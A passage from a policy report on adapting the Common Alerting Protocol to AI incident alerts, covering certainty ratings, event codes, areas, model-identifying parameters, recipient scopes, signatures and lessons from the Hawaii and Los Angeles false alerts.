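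There are still good reasons for a threshold. An agency can seldom tell a 5% risk from a 0.5% risk, and there are many more improbable threats than probable ones. If it sent alerts about twenty unrelated threats that each had a 5% probability, on average nineteen of them would not happen. Some people would then turn off alerts and miss the next tornado warning, because AI incidents share this channel with every other hazard.

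These reasons support a filter, but it should account for how many people could die. The rule could, for example, accept Possible when severity is Extreme, which would raise the number of passing combinations from 8 to 10. But Possible includes probabilities close to zero, so the change would also admit a threat with a probability of one in a thousand. A better rule would need a numerical probability, which CAP's certainty field does not contain. A 5% chance of 100,000 deaths surely falls under the first of the three goals that the FCC adopted for alerting systems in 2026, which is rapid notification of emergencies that "may put the public at risk".

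An officer could also get past the threshold by naming a different event, because the rule restricts the certainty values but does not specify which event they must describe. If the attackers have certainly stolen a pathogen, the officer can make the theft the subject of the alert, rate it Observed and argue that it poses an extraordinary threat to life. This workaround might be justified in a real emergency, but routine use would make the threshold meaningless and penalize officers who rate the harm honestly.

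### Probabilities in messages between authorities

This threshold applies only to alerts sent to phones, so few AI incident alerts would have to meet it. CAP itself has no minimum ratings, so one agency can send another a message rated Future, Moderate and Unlikely. In *CAP v1.1 IPAWS Public Review Profile*, the gateway to the phone operators would reject any message whose scope was not Public. It would therefore reject an alert restricted to a dozen hosting companies before checking its ratings.

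Such messages can also include numbers, in CAP's `parameter` fields. For the break-in at the power company, an agency could add these, which are invented for this report:

| Parameter name | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `probabilityEvent` | 0.90 | The break-in is real |
| `probabilityAI` | 0.60 | An AI agent is responsible, if the break-in is real |
| `probabilityHarm` | 0.20 | A power cut will follow, if the break-in is real |

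The certainty field would still rate the break-in as Likely, so recipients who did not understand the parameters would miss only the detail. Recipients who understood them could apply their own cut-offs. A hospital that depends on the power company might start its generators at a 20% risk of a power cut, while an office might wait. The parameters would also record uncertainty about the event, its cause and its consequences separately.

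In the first hour of an event, a probability such as 0.60 looks like a measurement even if two analysts guessed it. A range such as 0.4 to 0.8 would show the uncertainty better. The agencies would also have to agree on exact definitions, including the period in which the harm might occur, because a 20% chance of a power cut today is very different from a 20% chance this year.

Alternatively, an alert could use a separate info block for each band of probability. One block could describe a local power cut with a probability of 15% and a severity of Severe, and another a regional power cut with a probability of 3% and a severity of Extreme. Both blocks would have a certainty of Possible, so they would still need the numerical parameters to show the difference in probability.

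Separate blocks can also conflict with other rules. A receiver could treat a change from Observed to Possible as a forbidden override of the earlier block, even if the blocks described a theft and a later attack. The early IPAWS draft required all blocks in a message to relate to one incident and share an event code, which would make it hard to combine a theft and an attack. It would be safer to send two messages, or to put the numbers in the parameters of a single block.

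### How consistently people use the ratings

There is little evidence on how officers apply the three ratings or how well recipients understand them. Botterell attributes officers' reluctance to admit doubt to a fear of looking incompetent or weakening the warning, but he did not compare officers' ratings or test how well recipients understood them. If he is right, officers will choose Likely or Observed too often, and the phone threshold gives them another reason to.

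The alerts in the Red Cross federation's Alert Hub are now a large source of data. According to UNDRR, researchers are analysing their coverage of disaster-prone areas, their languages, the clarity of their recommended actions and the opportunities for public feedback. UNDRR does not mention the ratings or give any results. The same data could show how often authorities use each of the 125 combinations of ratings, and whether neighbouring countries rate the same storm the same way. It could not show whether the ratings were right or how readers interpreted them.

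The two definitions of a 50% probability show that even the training material is inconsistent, but not how much officers disagree in practice. Officers could disagree more about AI events than about storms, because a forecaster can check a rating against wind speeds and past damage, while an officer rating the theft of model weights has few earlier cases for comparison.

Before sending any AI incident alerts, an alerting authority could test whether duty officers rate incidents consistently by asking twenty of them to rate the same ten written incidents independently. Disagreement between Extreme and Severe would matter little for phone alerts, since both pass the threshold, but disagreement between Severe and Moderate would decide whether anyone received the message. If the officers disagreed often, a CAP profile could set the ratings for each type of event in advance.

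The authority also needs to test how recipients interpret the ratings. It could show security staff an alert rated Possible and ask what probability they think that means, and how soon they would act if the urgency were Expected. Staff who take Possible to mean about 40% will overreact to a 2% risk, and those who take Expected to be a forecast may wait for something to happen before they act.

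## Naming the AI system, the place affected and the action to take

After an officer rates an event, the info block still needs a category and an event name, and usually an area and an instruction. CAP has fixed lists of categories and of response types, which are codes for the action recipients should take. Neither list has an AI entry, so a sender has to combine general codes with free text. The AI examples that follow, and their codes, are this report's own illustrations.

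### The twelve categories

Each info block must have at least one of the twelve categories that OASIS defines:

| Code | Events |
|---|---|
| `Geo` | Geophysical, including landslides |
| `Met` | Weather, including floods |
| `Safety` | General emergencies and public safety |
| `Security` | Police and military matters, and threats to national or private security |
| `Rescue` | Searches, rescues and recovery work |
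| `Fire` | Fires, including rescues from them |
| `Health` | Disease outbreaks and other medical events |
| `Env` | Pollution and other harm to the environment |
| `Transport` | Public and private transport |
| `Infra` | Utilities, telecommunications and other infrastructure |
| `CBRNE` | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive threats and attacks |
| `Other` | Everything else |

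None of CAP's twelve event categories is for AI, or for cyber events in general. A sender cannot add another category, since a value outside the list makes the message invalid.

OASIS's *Event Terms List* (2025), a draft catalogue of event names and codes, defines the categories more fully. `Safety` is for unintentional dangers and `Security` is for intentional or premeditated ones. This distinction works for a gas leak or a burglary, but not for an AI agent that breaks into a server without being told to. No person intended the break-in, and people disagree about whether an agent can intend anything. An info block can have several categories, so the officer can choose both without having to decide whether the break-in was intentional.

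`Infra` suits an AI failure or attack that interrupts electricity, telecommunications or another service that society depends on. It is a poor fit for the theft of a model's weights, because the theft interrupts no service. `CBRNE` suits a case where someone is preparing a biological attack with AI help, because police and hospitals need to know about the weapon before they need to know about the AI system. `Other` is always valid, but a security team whose software selects only `Security` messages would not see the alert.

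CAP has no AI category, but an AI incident can still be categorized by what is happening. OASIS bases the category on the word in an event's name that describes what is happening, so a forest fire is a fire and a mountain rescue is a rescue. It criticizes "political terrorism" as an event name because it considers terrorism an ideology. "Artificial intelligence" doesn't describe what is happening either. If a faulty AI controller cuts off a city's electricity, the event is a power cut, and the people who deal with power cuts have to respond. The drawback is that nobody can select all AI incidents by category.

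The OASIS user's guide to the *Event Terms List* (2025) advises agencies to assign categories to each type of event in advance, because officers choosing categories during an emergency may interpret them differently. Agencies should take the category codes from the CAP standard, since the draft list writes the categories out in full and a message with "Infrastructure" instead of `Infra` is invalid.

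### Event names and event codes

The `event` field adds the detail that categories lack. According to the user's guide, it should name a type of event, such as "hurricane", rather than a specific one, such as "hurricane Katrina". "Unauthorized access to servers" follows this rule. "AI incident" would also be valid, but it could cover anything from a stolen model to a chatbot that gives bad advice.

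Agencies write this text in their own language and may reword it without notice, so OASIS recommends that receiving software act on `eventCode` instead. An event code consists of the name of a code list and a value from that list, and a message can have several codes from different lists.

OASIS's Event Terms List is meant to give all alert senders a common set of event codes. It began after the American Red Cross's Global Disaster Preparedness Center complained that senders named events too inconsistently for it to compare their alerts. A later draft keeps the 227 codes from the first registered edition, OASIS's *Event Terms List Version 1.0* (2021), and proposes more than 120 new terms, which will get codes only after a public review.

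Three existing codes cover digital events: OET-051 (cybercrime threat), OET-070 (electronic infrastructure issue) and OET-116 (internet service issue). The draft would add "data breach", "malware issue", "drone conflict" and "unidentified animal", but no code for AI or for unauthorized access to a computer.

The four AI events from the previous section could have these entries:

| Event | Text in `event` | Categories | Nearest existing code |
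|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of model weights | Theft of AI model | Security | OET-051, cybercrime threat |
| AI agent in hospital servers | Unauthorized access to hospital servers | Security, Safety, Health | OET-051, cybercrime threat |
| Planned biological attack with AI help | Threat of biological attack | CBRNE, Security | OET-022, biological hazard |
| Model recommends wrong doses | Unsafe dosing advice | Safety, Health | OET-149, product safety issue |

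These codes lose a lot of detail. The theft and the hospital intrusion share a code, although hosting companies need the alert about the theft and hospitals need the one about the intrusion. "Cybercrime" also implies a crime, which is wrong if the agent belongs to a security firm that the hospital hired. For the wrong doses, "drug safety issue" (OET-065) looks like a closer match, but it could lead pharmacists to look for a contaminated batch of medicine.

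If no code on the list fits, the sender should use OET-000, "other". The user's guide recommends this over leaving the code out, because it shows that the sender looked for a match. It also recommends including at least one code from the list in every message, even restricted and private messages. A group of companies and agencies could add its own more precise code, such as one for stolen model weights, alongside the listed code for "cybercrime threat", which recipients outside the group would still understand.

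Shared codes help only if senders use them. According to the *Report of the 2025 CAP Implementation Workshop and Training*, aggregators have trouble sorting alerts even into familiar types such as fire, flood and disease. They would find it harder still to pick out AI incidents, because senders have no common term for them.

The draft also deals with the clash Krause found between two editions of the codes. OASIS supports the October 2021 codes but no longer supports the November 2020 ones. Systems that still use the older codes have to label them "v1.2", because OASIS wrote them for CAP 1.2. The newer codes belong to "v1.0" of the list, so a programmer could easily mistake the older edition for the later one.

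Anyone can propose a new term to OASIS by submitting a definition and suggested categories. "AI agent intrusion" would have a better chance of being accepted than "rogue AI" because it names an event.

### Areas for events without a territory

An area block must have a text description, and it can add three kinds of location data:

- a polygon, which is a list of at least four points, with the last repeating the first
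- a circle, which is a central point and a radius in kilometres
- a geocode, which is a code from any geographic system, such as postal codes

A geocode is useful only to recipients who know its coding system, so OASIS advises senders to add an equivalent shape where possible. A sender can also set a minimum and maximum altitude, for instance to reach aircraft. But the area block cannot limit an alert to users of a particular AI model.

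AI incidents often follow software instead of territory. If version 4.2 of a model starts to recommend wrong doses, pharmacies in Lisbon and Toronto may have the problem while their neighbours, who still use version 4.1, do not. The sender has several options:

| Option | Effect on software that filters by area | Best use |
|---|---|---|
| No area block | Finds no match, and some services reject the message | Alerts sent directly to named recipients |
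| Text only, such as "pharmacies worldwide" | Finds no match, but people can read it | Closed groups whose software expects an area |
| List of affected countries | Matches everyone in those countries | Events in which each government must act |
| The whole world | Matches everyone | Hardly any |

No two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 km apart, which is half the planet's circumference, so a circle with that radius covers the whole Earth wherever its centre is. Such a circle is valid CAP, but it doesn't narrow down who receives the alert. The FOSS Public Alert Server, the volunteer aggregator that Krause helps run, lets apps subscribe to an area and notifies them when an alert affects it. If it relayed a public alert with a whole-earth circle, it would notify every subscriber about a fault that concerned a few thousand pharmacies.

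The standard has a precedent for describing an area in text without giving its shape. OASIS's sample terrorism alert from the US Department of Homeland Security gives its area as "U.S. nationwide and interests worldwide" and includes no coordinates. People can understand this description, but a program cannot use it to determine whether an American company's office in Singapore is covered.

A list of countries is more precise, provided that senders and recipients agree on what the list represents. OASIS calls the area both the "affected area" and the "target area", and for an AI incident these can be in different countries. For example, an agent running on a server in Ireland might attack hospitals in Japan. The area should be Ireland if the sender wants the hosting company to shut the agent down, or Japan if the sender wants hospitals to block an account. A sender who needs both actions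 should use two info blocks, because software processing a single block with both countries could not determine which instruction applied where.

CAP combines all the areas in a block, so adding a second area widens the target and cannot narrow it. To reach only German pharmacies that use version 4.2, the sender would have to give Germany as the area and put the version somewhere else in the message. Software that filters only by area would still show the alert to every pharmacy in Germany.

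For most AI incident alerts, it is therefore better to choose recipients through the message's addressing and describe them in the optional `audience` field, for example as "pharmacies using version 4.2". An area is useful when the harm is tied to a place, such as a chemical plant with a faulty AI controller. A cloud provider's data centre region could also serve as a geocode because it is a real place, but the customers it serves may be anywhere.

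### Identifying the model and the service

CAP has no field for the name of an AI system. The best place for it is a `parameter`, as with the numerical probabilities in the previous section. Technical indicators (traces of an attack, such as account names or network addresses) can also go in parameters if there are only a few. A longer list needs a separate file, linked from a `resource` block.

| Information | Field | Invented example |
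|---|---|---|
| Developer | Parameter `modelDeveloper` | Example AI |
| Exact model version | Parameter `modelVersion` | example-4.2-20260915 |
| Affected service | Parameter `affectedService` | Pharmacy dosing assistant |
| Single indicator | Parameter `indicatorAccount` | svc-backup7 |
| Long list of indicators | Resource | File with 3,000 network addresses |

The alert should give both the model version and the names of affected products. A developer can sell one model under several names, and a pharmacist may know only the product that another company built on it. The developer's engineers need the exact version to find the fault.

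Senders and recipients have to agree on the parameter names beforehand because a mismatch causes no error. If the sender uses `modelVersion` and a hospital's software looks for `aiModel`, the message is valid and arrives normally, but the software finds no version and blocks nothing. The sender should therefore repeat the essential names in the description, where people can read them.

The values need rules as well. In OASIS's sample earthquake report, the magnitude is "3.4 Ml" and the depth is "11.8 mi.", so a program has to separate each number from its unit. The report also has a parameter called `Version` with the value 1, but the message is an update whose identifier ends in ".2", so readers cannot tell what `Version` refers to. In an AI incident alert, it could refer to the message, the model or the code list, so a more specific name such as `modelVersion` is safer.

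Parameters form a flat list and cannot be grouped. If an alert names two developers and two model versions, a program cannot reliably match each version to its developer. The sender can put the developer and version in one value, such as "Example AI, version 4.2", or use a separate info block for each model.

A resource block should give the file's size if the file is online. It can also include a digest, a short code computed from the file's contents, so that recipients can detect errors in the copy they download. A hospital that has disconnected its servers may be unable to download the file. The sender cannot embed the file in every message instead, because OASIS allows embedded files only for one-way links such as broadcasts, and only if all direct recipients can process them. This is another reason to put the most important indicators in the message itself.

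### The nine response types

The response type specifies the kind of action recipients should take, and the `instruction` field gives the details. OASIS defines nine types: Shelter, Evacuate, Prepare, Execute, Avoid, Monitor, Assess, AllClear and None. The response type is optional, and an info block can have more than one.

Suppose an AI agent in a rented cloud account is logging in to hospital servers and may have tampered with one hospital's chat assistant. Four kinds of recipient need different instructions:

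| Recipient | Response type | Instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | Execute: carry out a pre-planned activity | Carry out containment plan 2 now: suspend account 4471, preserve its disks and confirm to the duty desk by 15:30 UTC. |
| Another government | Assess: evaluate the information in the message | Find out whether svc-backup7 has logged in to hospitals in your country. Send your assessment to the duty desk by 18:00 UTC. |
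| Hospital | Monitor: follow the information sources described | Watch login records for svc-backup7 until 08:00 UTC on 9 June. If it appears, disable it and call the duty desk. |
| Public | Avoid: stay away from the event | Do not use Northtown Hospital's chat assistant. It may give dangerous advice. Phone the hospital instead, or emergency services if life is at risk. |

All four instructions stay within the 27 words that Alert SouthBay allows for a whole message. According to the 2025 workshop report, a message's three points should be the impact, the disruption and the call to action. Only the public instruction explains the danger, because a member of the public may see only one or two sentences. Security staff can read the description. The public alert also needs its own event name, such as "unsafe hospital chat service", because people can avoid a chat assistant but not a server intrusion.

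The response type "Execute" works only if the provider already has a plan. CAP has no response type for an unplanned action, such as blocking an account discovered ten minutes ago. The sender could leave out the response type and rely on the instruction. Providers and agencies would do better to agree in advance on a few numbered plans, such as one to preserve logs and another to suspend an account, and to name the account in each alert.

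OASIS advises against using the response type Assess in public warnings. Analysts can compare an alert with their own records, but most people have no such records and need to be told what to do. The CAP schema does not enforce this advice, so a public message that uses Assess passes validation. Software for writing AI incident alerts should warn the sender when a public message uses Assess.

Prepare would suit a hospital that is not yet under attack but should print its medication charts in case it has to disconnect. Shelter and Evacuate should keep their physical meanings. If an officer used Evacuate for moving data to another provider, staff could see the code displayed as a symbol on a device and leave the building.

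The response type does not show whether an instruction is an order or advice. Gutbrod, the weather entrepreneur who criticized inconsistent feeds, told the 2025 workshop that the public needs a clearer distinction between authoritative alarms, such as those for an evacuation, and advisory alerts. Cloud providers also need this distinction, because a provider that suspends an innocent customer's account may have to defend its decision and will want to know whether a law required the suspension or an agency requested it. The sender should state in the instruction whether the action is required or requested, and name any law that requires it.

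## Choosing recipients, authenticating senders and correcting false alerts

Once the info block is ready, the officer has to choose who receives the alert. Every CAP message has one of three scopes: Public, Restricted or Private. A wider scope reaches more people who can help, but also more who could misuse the information. Recipients need a way to tell whether the alert is genuine, and the sender needs a way to correct it.

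### Four audiences and three scopes

The scopes below are this report's own suggestions for AI incident alerts.

| Audience | Scope | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Developers and cloud providers | Private | Only a few named companies can shut down the agent or suspend the account |
| National response teams, which handle cyberattacks for a government | Restricted | They must pass the alert on to companies that the sender cannot list |
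| Other governments | Private | The alert goes to one duty desk per government, and a leak could look like a public accusation |
| The public | Public | Everyone in danger needs the warning |

The scope is part of the envelope, so it applies to every info block. An officer therefore needs two messages to tell a cloud provider which account to suspend and the public which chatbot to avoid. The public message should not list the private one in `references`, because that would reveal that the private one exists. If the messages share an incident name, it should be neutral, because a name like "weights-theft-example-ai" would reveal what the public description leaves out.

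OASIS requires a Private message to list its recipients in the `addresses` field, but the CAP schema makes the field optional, so a Private message with no recipients passes validation. Every recipient can also read the whole list. If a message goes to twelve hospitals with the same weakness, anyone who obtains it can see which hospitals to attack. Sending twelve separate messages would avoid this, but the sender would then have to correct any error in all twelve.

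The `restriction` field of a Restricted message describes its audience in free text, such as "national response teams and the hospitals they serve". Software cannot enforce this text, so the restriction depends on people following it. Cybersecurity formats have standard confidentiality marks. A group using CAP could agree on similar marks and put them in the envelope's `code` field, which is for special handling instructions.

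An alert may go first to one developer and later to hundreds of companies. The new recipients should get a message of type Alert, because an Update would refer them to an earlier message they never received.

### Secrecy depends on the channel

An alert's scope is only a label and does not control who can read it. A Private message is a readable text file unless somebody encrypts it, and any server that handles it can keep a copy. If an officer accidentally publishes a Restricted alert in an open feed, anyone can read it.

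OASIS notes that existing XML security tools can protect CAP messages, but warns against using them indiscriminately. A hospital that has lost the key can't read an encrypted alert. It is usually simpler to send an ordinary CAP message over an encrypted connection to recipients who have to log in.

Alerts must also go through a channel that the attacker cannot read. If an AI agent has broken into a hospital's e-mail, an alert sent there could reveal which account the defenders are about to block. Hospitals should register a contact outside their own network in advance, such as a separate mobile phone.

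### Warning the public about an unfixed weakness

An early public warning reaches users whom nobody can list, but it also points attackers to the flaw. Whether it does more good than harm depends on how many users can protect themselves before a fix is ready and how much the warning helps attackers.

In this example with invented figures, 1,000 companies use an AI agent with a flaw that will take three days to repair. Attackers who know about the flaw break into 2% of the exposed companies each day. A public alert would lead 600 companies to switch the agent off, but it would also attract imitators, raising the daily rate to 10%.

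| | No public alert | Public alert |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed companies | 1,000 | 400 |
| Broken into each day | 2% | 10% |
| Total broken into after three days | 59 | 108 |

The public alert would nearly double the number of break-ins. It would reduce them only if more than 78% of companies switched the agent off. If the flaw were already widely known, the break-in rate among companies still using the agent would stay at 2%, so every company that switched it off would reduce the number of break-ins.

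An agency can reduce the risk by limiting who receives the technical details. For example, it could publicly advise companies to switch off a named booking agent until Thursday, and send the details only to the developer and the response teams. Some risk remains, because a skilled attacker may be able to find the flaw from the product's name.

The argument for secrecy is much weaker when a fault harms people even without an attacker. If a model is recommending wrong doses, warning the public helps patients a lot and gives criminals little they can use.

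### Who is entitled to send an alert

A recipient needs to know whether an alert comes from the organization it names, and whether that organization is entitled to issue it. WMO and ITU developed the Register of Alerting Authorities to address the second question. It gives each official institution a unique designator to use in its CAP messages.

Each country's permanent representative to WMO nominates the editors who maintain that country's entries. In its August 2026 letter, WMO thanks these representatives together with their national weather services, so an AI security agency would probably have to go through weather officials to be listed.

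Like WMO's new regulations, the register is for weather and environmental hazards. WMO does not mention AI or cyber hazards, and no country is confirmed to have used the register to designate an authority for either. A recipient should therefore not treat an entry as proof of authority over AI incidents. For example, a weather service may be entitled to warn of a flood but have no right to tell a cloud provider to suspend an account.

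The designator also cannot prove who sent a message, because a forger can copy it from an earlier alert.

Companies and agencies that exchange AI incident alerts would need their own list of authorized senders. The list could give the hazards and territory each sender covers, a public key for checking its signatures, and its telephone number. A developer that discovers an incident could pass the facts to a listed agency, which would send the alert and name the developer in CAP's `source` field. Recipients would then get the alert from an official sender, but the extra step would delay an urgent message.

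### What a digital signature proves

The FCC's *Wireless Emergency Alerts; the Emergency Alert System* (2026) explains how digital signatures work. The sender's software computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the message, and encrypts the hash with a private key that only the sender has. The receiver decrypts the hash with the matching public key and compares it with a hash computed from the message that arrived. If the two match, the message came from the holder of the private key and nobody has changed it since.

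Receivers also need a certificate that links the public key to an organization. Certificates are typically valid for a year, so receivers have to keep fetching new ones. IPAWS, the US federal alert system, makes this easier. More than 2,000 alerting authorities use it and must sign their alerts. IPAWS keeps their public keys and adds its own signature to every alert it issues, so a radio station needs only the IPAWS certificate to check them. A similar hub for AI incident alerts would spare hospitals from tracking every agency's keys, but anyone who stole the hub's private key could forge alerts that would deceive all of them.

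Signatures are optional in CAP. OASIS forbids software to reject a signed message merely because it cannot verify the signature. It must continue processing the message and should tell the user that verification failed. This rule is sensible for a tornado warning, which people should get even if their receiver is too old to verify signatures. It would be dangerous for an alert instructing companies to disconnect their servers if the software processed the alert by carrying out the instruction.

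American broadcasters follow a stricter rule. They must reject a CAP alert with an invalid signature, but they may transmit one with no signature. In June 2026, the FCC proposed requiring them to reject unsigned alerts too. One of its advisory councils had warned that checking signatures could delay alerts or block valid ones. In the 2023 nationwide test, only 23 of 20,682 participants, or about one in 900, reported signature problems. However, a planned test is easier than a disaster in which receivers lose their internet connection and cannot fetch new certificates.

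For AI incident alerts, recipients could follow OASIS's rule by displaying a message they cannot verify while withholding any automatic action:

| Result of the check | Display | Automatic action |
|---|---|---|
| Valid signature from a listed authority | Normal | Only plans agreed in advance |
| No signature, or the software cannot check it | With a clear warning | None until a person confirms the alert |
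| Invalid signature | To security staff only, as a possible forgery | None |

Somebody could resend a genuine alert from last month with its signature still valid, so software should also check the sending time, the expiry time and whether it has already received the identifier. The signature protects only the CAP file and is lost when a station converts the alert into the older broadcast codes. According to the FCC, adding a signature to those codes could delay an alert by 8.6 seconds, and by more if several stations relayed it in turn.

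### Hawaii, Los Angeles and a forged alert

A signature also does not show that an alert is true. Two of the three false alerts below came from genuine official agencies.

| False alert | Cause | Reach | Time to correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile alert, Hawaii, 13 January 2018 | An officer mistook a drill for an attack | The whole state | 13 minutes on social media, 38 minutes through the alert systems |
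| Evacuation warning, Los Angeles, 9 January 2025 | Software failed to pass on the target area | Nearly 10 million people | Cancelled in under 3 minutes, corrected after about 20 |
| Forged warning on US television, more than a decade ago | Intruders got into poorly protected equipment | Viewers in several states | No reliable figure |

The night supervisor at Hawaii's emergency management agency started a missile drill with a few minutes' notice, just as the day shift was arriving. Honolulu Civil Beat's *Botched Hawaii Missile Alert Prompts Advice on Alert Drills* (2018) reports that the day supervisor did not realize the day officers were taking part and was not there to supervise them. Other officers heard "exercise, exercise, exercise" in the recorded message that began the drill. The officer at the terminal later reported believing the attack was real, according to the FCC, which had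 not been able to interview the officer. At 8:07 am, the agency told the whole state to seek shelter from an incoming missile and added "THIS IS NOT A DRILL".

Better message fields would not have prevented this. CAP already has the status Exercise, but an officer who believes the attack is real will choose Actual. The software's design contributed more to the error. It listed templates for real alerts and tests together, and its confirmation prompt read only "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?", to which anyone who meant to send a real alert would click "yes".

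The agency noticed its mistake very quickly but was slow to correct it because, as KPBS (2018) reports, the agency had no standard procedure for correcting an alert. The FCC's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency January 13, 2018 False Alert* concludes that reasonable safeguards would have prevented both the alert and the delay. Ontario was even slower in 2020. Rozdilsky and Baldasaro recount that a duty officer there sent a false alert about a nuclear power plant, and the province took 108 minutes to correct it.

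Los Angeles County reacted much faster. Its officers had meant to warn only people near the Kenneth Fire, but the map outline of the evacuation area did not reach IPAWS, and the warning went to the whole county. *Congressman Robert Garcia Releases Oversight Report on Lessons From Kenneth Fire* (Office of Congressman Robert Garcia, 2025) reports that the software company, Genasys, blamed a probable network disruption, and that its system did not warn the county that the outline was missing. Los Angeles County (2025) writes that it knew of no obvious anomaly on the screen while its staff drafted the alert.

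Stricter rules for message fields would have helped here, because the gateway could have rejected an evacuation alert without an outline instead of sending it to everybody. The text was also vague. Campus Safety's *False Los Angeles Wildfire Evacuation Warnings Spark Panic* (2025) quotes it as announcing an evacuation warning "in your area", which recipients would naturally take to mean them. If it had named the neighbourhood, people in Long Beach could have seen that it was a mistake.

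The county cancelled the alert after 2 minutes and 47 seconds, but a cancellation cannot recall an alert that a phone has already displayed. The FCC found that some mobile operators broadcast each alert only once, so their networks would have had nothing left to stop. A Cancel also withdraws the warning for people who are in danger. The county therefore needed its second message, which explained that the warning did not apply to people outside the fire area.

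Over the following days, some phones displayed old alerts again. The county attributed this to mobile masts that sent stored messages when their power returned, and Soraya Sutherlin of Alert SouthBay gave a similar explanation at the 2025 CAP workshop. The Office of Congressman Robert Garcia rejected that explanation in May 2025 and blamed network overload, long alert durations and a lack of unique identifiers.

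The FCC has since described how the identifiers could cause duplicates. Operators number alerts differently, and one operator gives the same alert a different number on each generation of its network. A phone that switches between generations may therefore treat an alert it has already received as new. This is more specific than the explanation about masts, but the FCC calls it only a potential source of some of the duplicates. Power cuts could also have contributed by making phones switch networks.

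CAP already uniquely identifies every message, so the fault was in delivery. The FCC proposes that all operators use a short universal number derived from the one IPAWS assigns to each CAP message.

A forged alert told television viewers that the dead were rising from their graves. The attackers had gained access to alerting equipment that still had default passwords (FCC, 2026). Lerman Senter's *New EAS Security Rules Take Effect Soon* says stations have had to change such passwords since 29 September 2026. *FCC Adopts New Rules to Modernize Emergency Alert System* explains that they must also install security updates promptly. Requiring signatures on CAP messages would help against forgeries sent from outside, but not against an intruder who controls the equipment that checks the signatures.

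### How false alarms affect later alerts

Many officials believe that false or irrelevant alerts make people ignore later ones. In comments to the FCC, Harris County, Texas, complained that the public was "inundated with messages that are not relevant to them". Washington State's emergency managers wrote that alerts must be accurate and free of duplicates to maintain trust. Botterell commented that people rarely object to warnings relevant to them.

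These comments are weak evidence about false alarms because they are practitioners' views, and most concern true alerts that reach the wrong people. That problem is common. In tests with 37 agencies in 2022, the FCC found that more than two thirds of phones capable of suppressing an alert from outside their area failed to do so. But the tests did not measure whether the owners ignored the next alert. The investigations of the Hawaii and Los Angeles alerts described here also do not show how many people later disobeyed a genuine warning.

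The larger the effect, the more likely an intrusion must be before an alert is worthwhile. In the earlier example, an alert about a real intrusion would save companies $10 million and a false alarm would cost $100,000 in staff time, so an alert was worthwhile if the probability of an intrusion was above about 1%. Suppose 80% of companies normally follow such alerts, but only 70% follow the first one after a false alarm. If that next alert is genuine and equally valuable, it saves $1.25 million less, a reduction of one eighth. Adding this loss to the staff time raises the total cost of the false alarm to $1.35 million and the minimum probability to about 12%.

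An authority that sends AI incident alerts to a closed group could measure this effect by recording how many companies took the recommended action, and how quickly, before and after each false alarm.

Fear of false alarms can also delay real warnings. Steven Kuhr, a former head of emergency management for New York State, told ProPublica that officials are reluctant to send emergency messages because "You don't want to get it wrong." ProPublica reports that Kerr County, Texas, sent no IPAWS alerts about the flash floods of July 2025. Associated Press' *LA County response to deadly fires slowed by lack of resources* (2025) reports that an outside review found outdated alert policies and a lack of resources had delayed evacuation warnings during the January fires. An AI alerting authority that responded to the three false alerts described above by adding many layers of approval could easily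 do more harm than it prevented.

### Checks for an AI incident alert

The following timetable, devised for this report, illustrates how an agency could check an alert without losing much time. The alert is an instruction to 43 hospitals to look for an account that an AI agent may be using.

| Time (UTC) | Step |
|---|---|
| 14:00 | An officer starts writing the alert from a template |
| 14:04 | A second officer reads the finished message and approves it |
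| 14:05 | The agency signs and sends it, with an expiry time of 15:15 |
| 14:15 | Officers telephone hospitals that have not sent an Ack |
| 15:00 | The agency sends an update, or a correction if it has not already done so |

Two-person approval would probably have prevented the Hawaii alert, because other officers in the room knew that it was an exercise. According to KPBS, the FCC's recommendations include having more than one person confirm the wording. In Los Angeles, a second person looking at the same screen might not have noticed anything wrong. The second officer should therefore check the message as the gateway received it, including its scope and addresses. The final prompt should state what will happen, for example "Send an ACTUAL alert to 43 hospitals?" If no second officer is available within a few minutes, a named deputy should be able to approve the alert by telephone.

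Recipients should confirm an alert by a second channel before they do anything disruptive. They can search their logs as soon as they receive a signed message, but should check with the agency before disconnecting their servers. They must not rely on the telephone number in the alert's `contact` field, which CAP provides for follow-up and confirmation, because a forger could put their own number there. They should use a number from a list they already have.

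Telephone confirmation is too slow for large groups. If 200 hospitals each make a two-minute call to a desk with two officers, the last hospital waits more than three hours. A separate secure web page that lists the identifiers of genuine alerts would be quicker.

Acks help the agency find hospitals that have missed the alert. If 37 of the 43 have replied by 14:15, officers have only six to call. The agency can also use the list of replies to check that every hospital that acknowledged the alert also acknowledges its withdrawal.

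A short expiry time limits the damage from late delivery and from somebody resending an old message. It may also reduce duplicates. The FCC describes phones that delete their record of a 24-hour alert slightly before the network stops sending it, and then display it again. After an AI incident alert expires, software should not start new automatic actions based on it. Software also should not automatically undo a block already in place, since the intruder may still be there.

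The agency should write its corrections in advance and let the officer who discovers an error send one without waiting for a meeting. It needs at least two templates, because a false alert requires a different correction from a true alert that went to the wrong people. The first could read: "False alarm. The account svc-backup7 belongs to an authorized test. Re-enable it and reconnect any servers you disconnected because of our 14:05 alert." The second has to tell the wrong recipients to disregard the alert while keeping it in force for the hospitals in danger. The agency could send this correction as a separate message to the wrong recipients, since a Cancel would withdraw the original for everybody.

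Exercises should cover corrections as well as alerts. Hawaii's agency ran six missile drills in the eight days up to its 

false alert but had no plan for withdrawing a false alert. Honolulu Civil Beat reports that the FCC considered this frequency far above normal and thought that drilling so often without proper safeguards made a false alert more likely. The FCC also advised Hawaii to leave "This is not a drill" out of future missile tests, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Botched missile alert inspires broad FCC recommendations*.

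For AI incident alerts, an agency could sign exercise messages with a separate key that live systems do not accept. If an officer then mistakenly gave an exercise message the status Actual, hospitals' software would still reject it.

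## Choosing between a CAP profile and other message formats

Many of the rules suggested so far for AI incident alerts, such as a required expiry time and agreed parameter names, go beyond the CAP standard. Agencies and companies that want to exchange alerts could write these rules into a CAP profile. They could also use a format from cybersecurity or AI incident reporting, either instead of CAP or combined with it.

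### How existing profiles work

A profile adds rules to CAP without changing the format. Public Safety Canada's *Introduction and Rule Set 1.0* explains that every valid message under the Canadian profile is also valid CAP. Software written for plain CAP can therefore read these messages, but it won't detect violations of the profile's extra rules.

OASIS's *Common Alerting Protocol, v. 1.2 USA Integrated Public Alert and Warning System* (2009) contains the rules for IPAWS, the US federal system. They combine the needs of three delivery systems: broadcasting, weather radio and mobile phones. Four items that CAP leaves optional become compulsory:

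- `code`, which must include "IPAWSv1.0" so that receivers know which rules apply
- `eventCode`
- `expires`
- at least one `area` block

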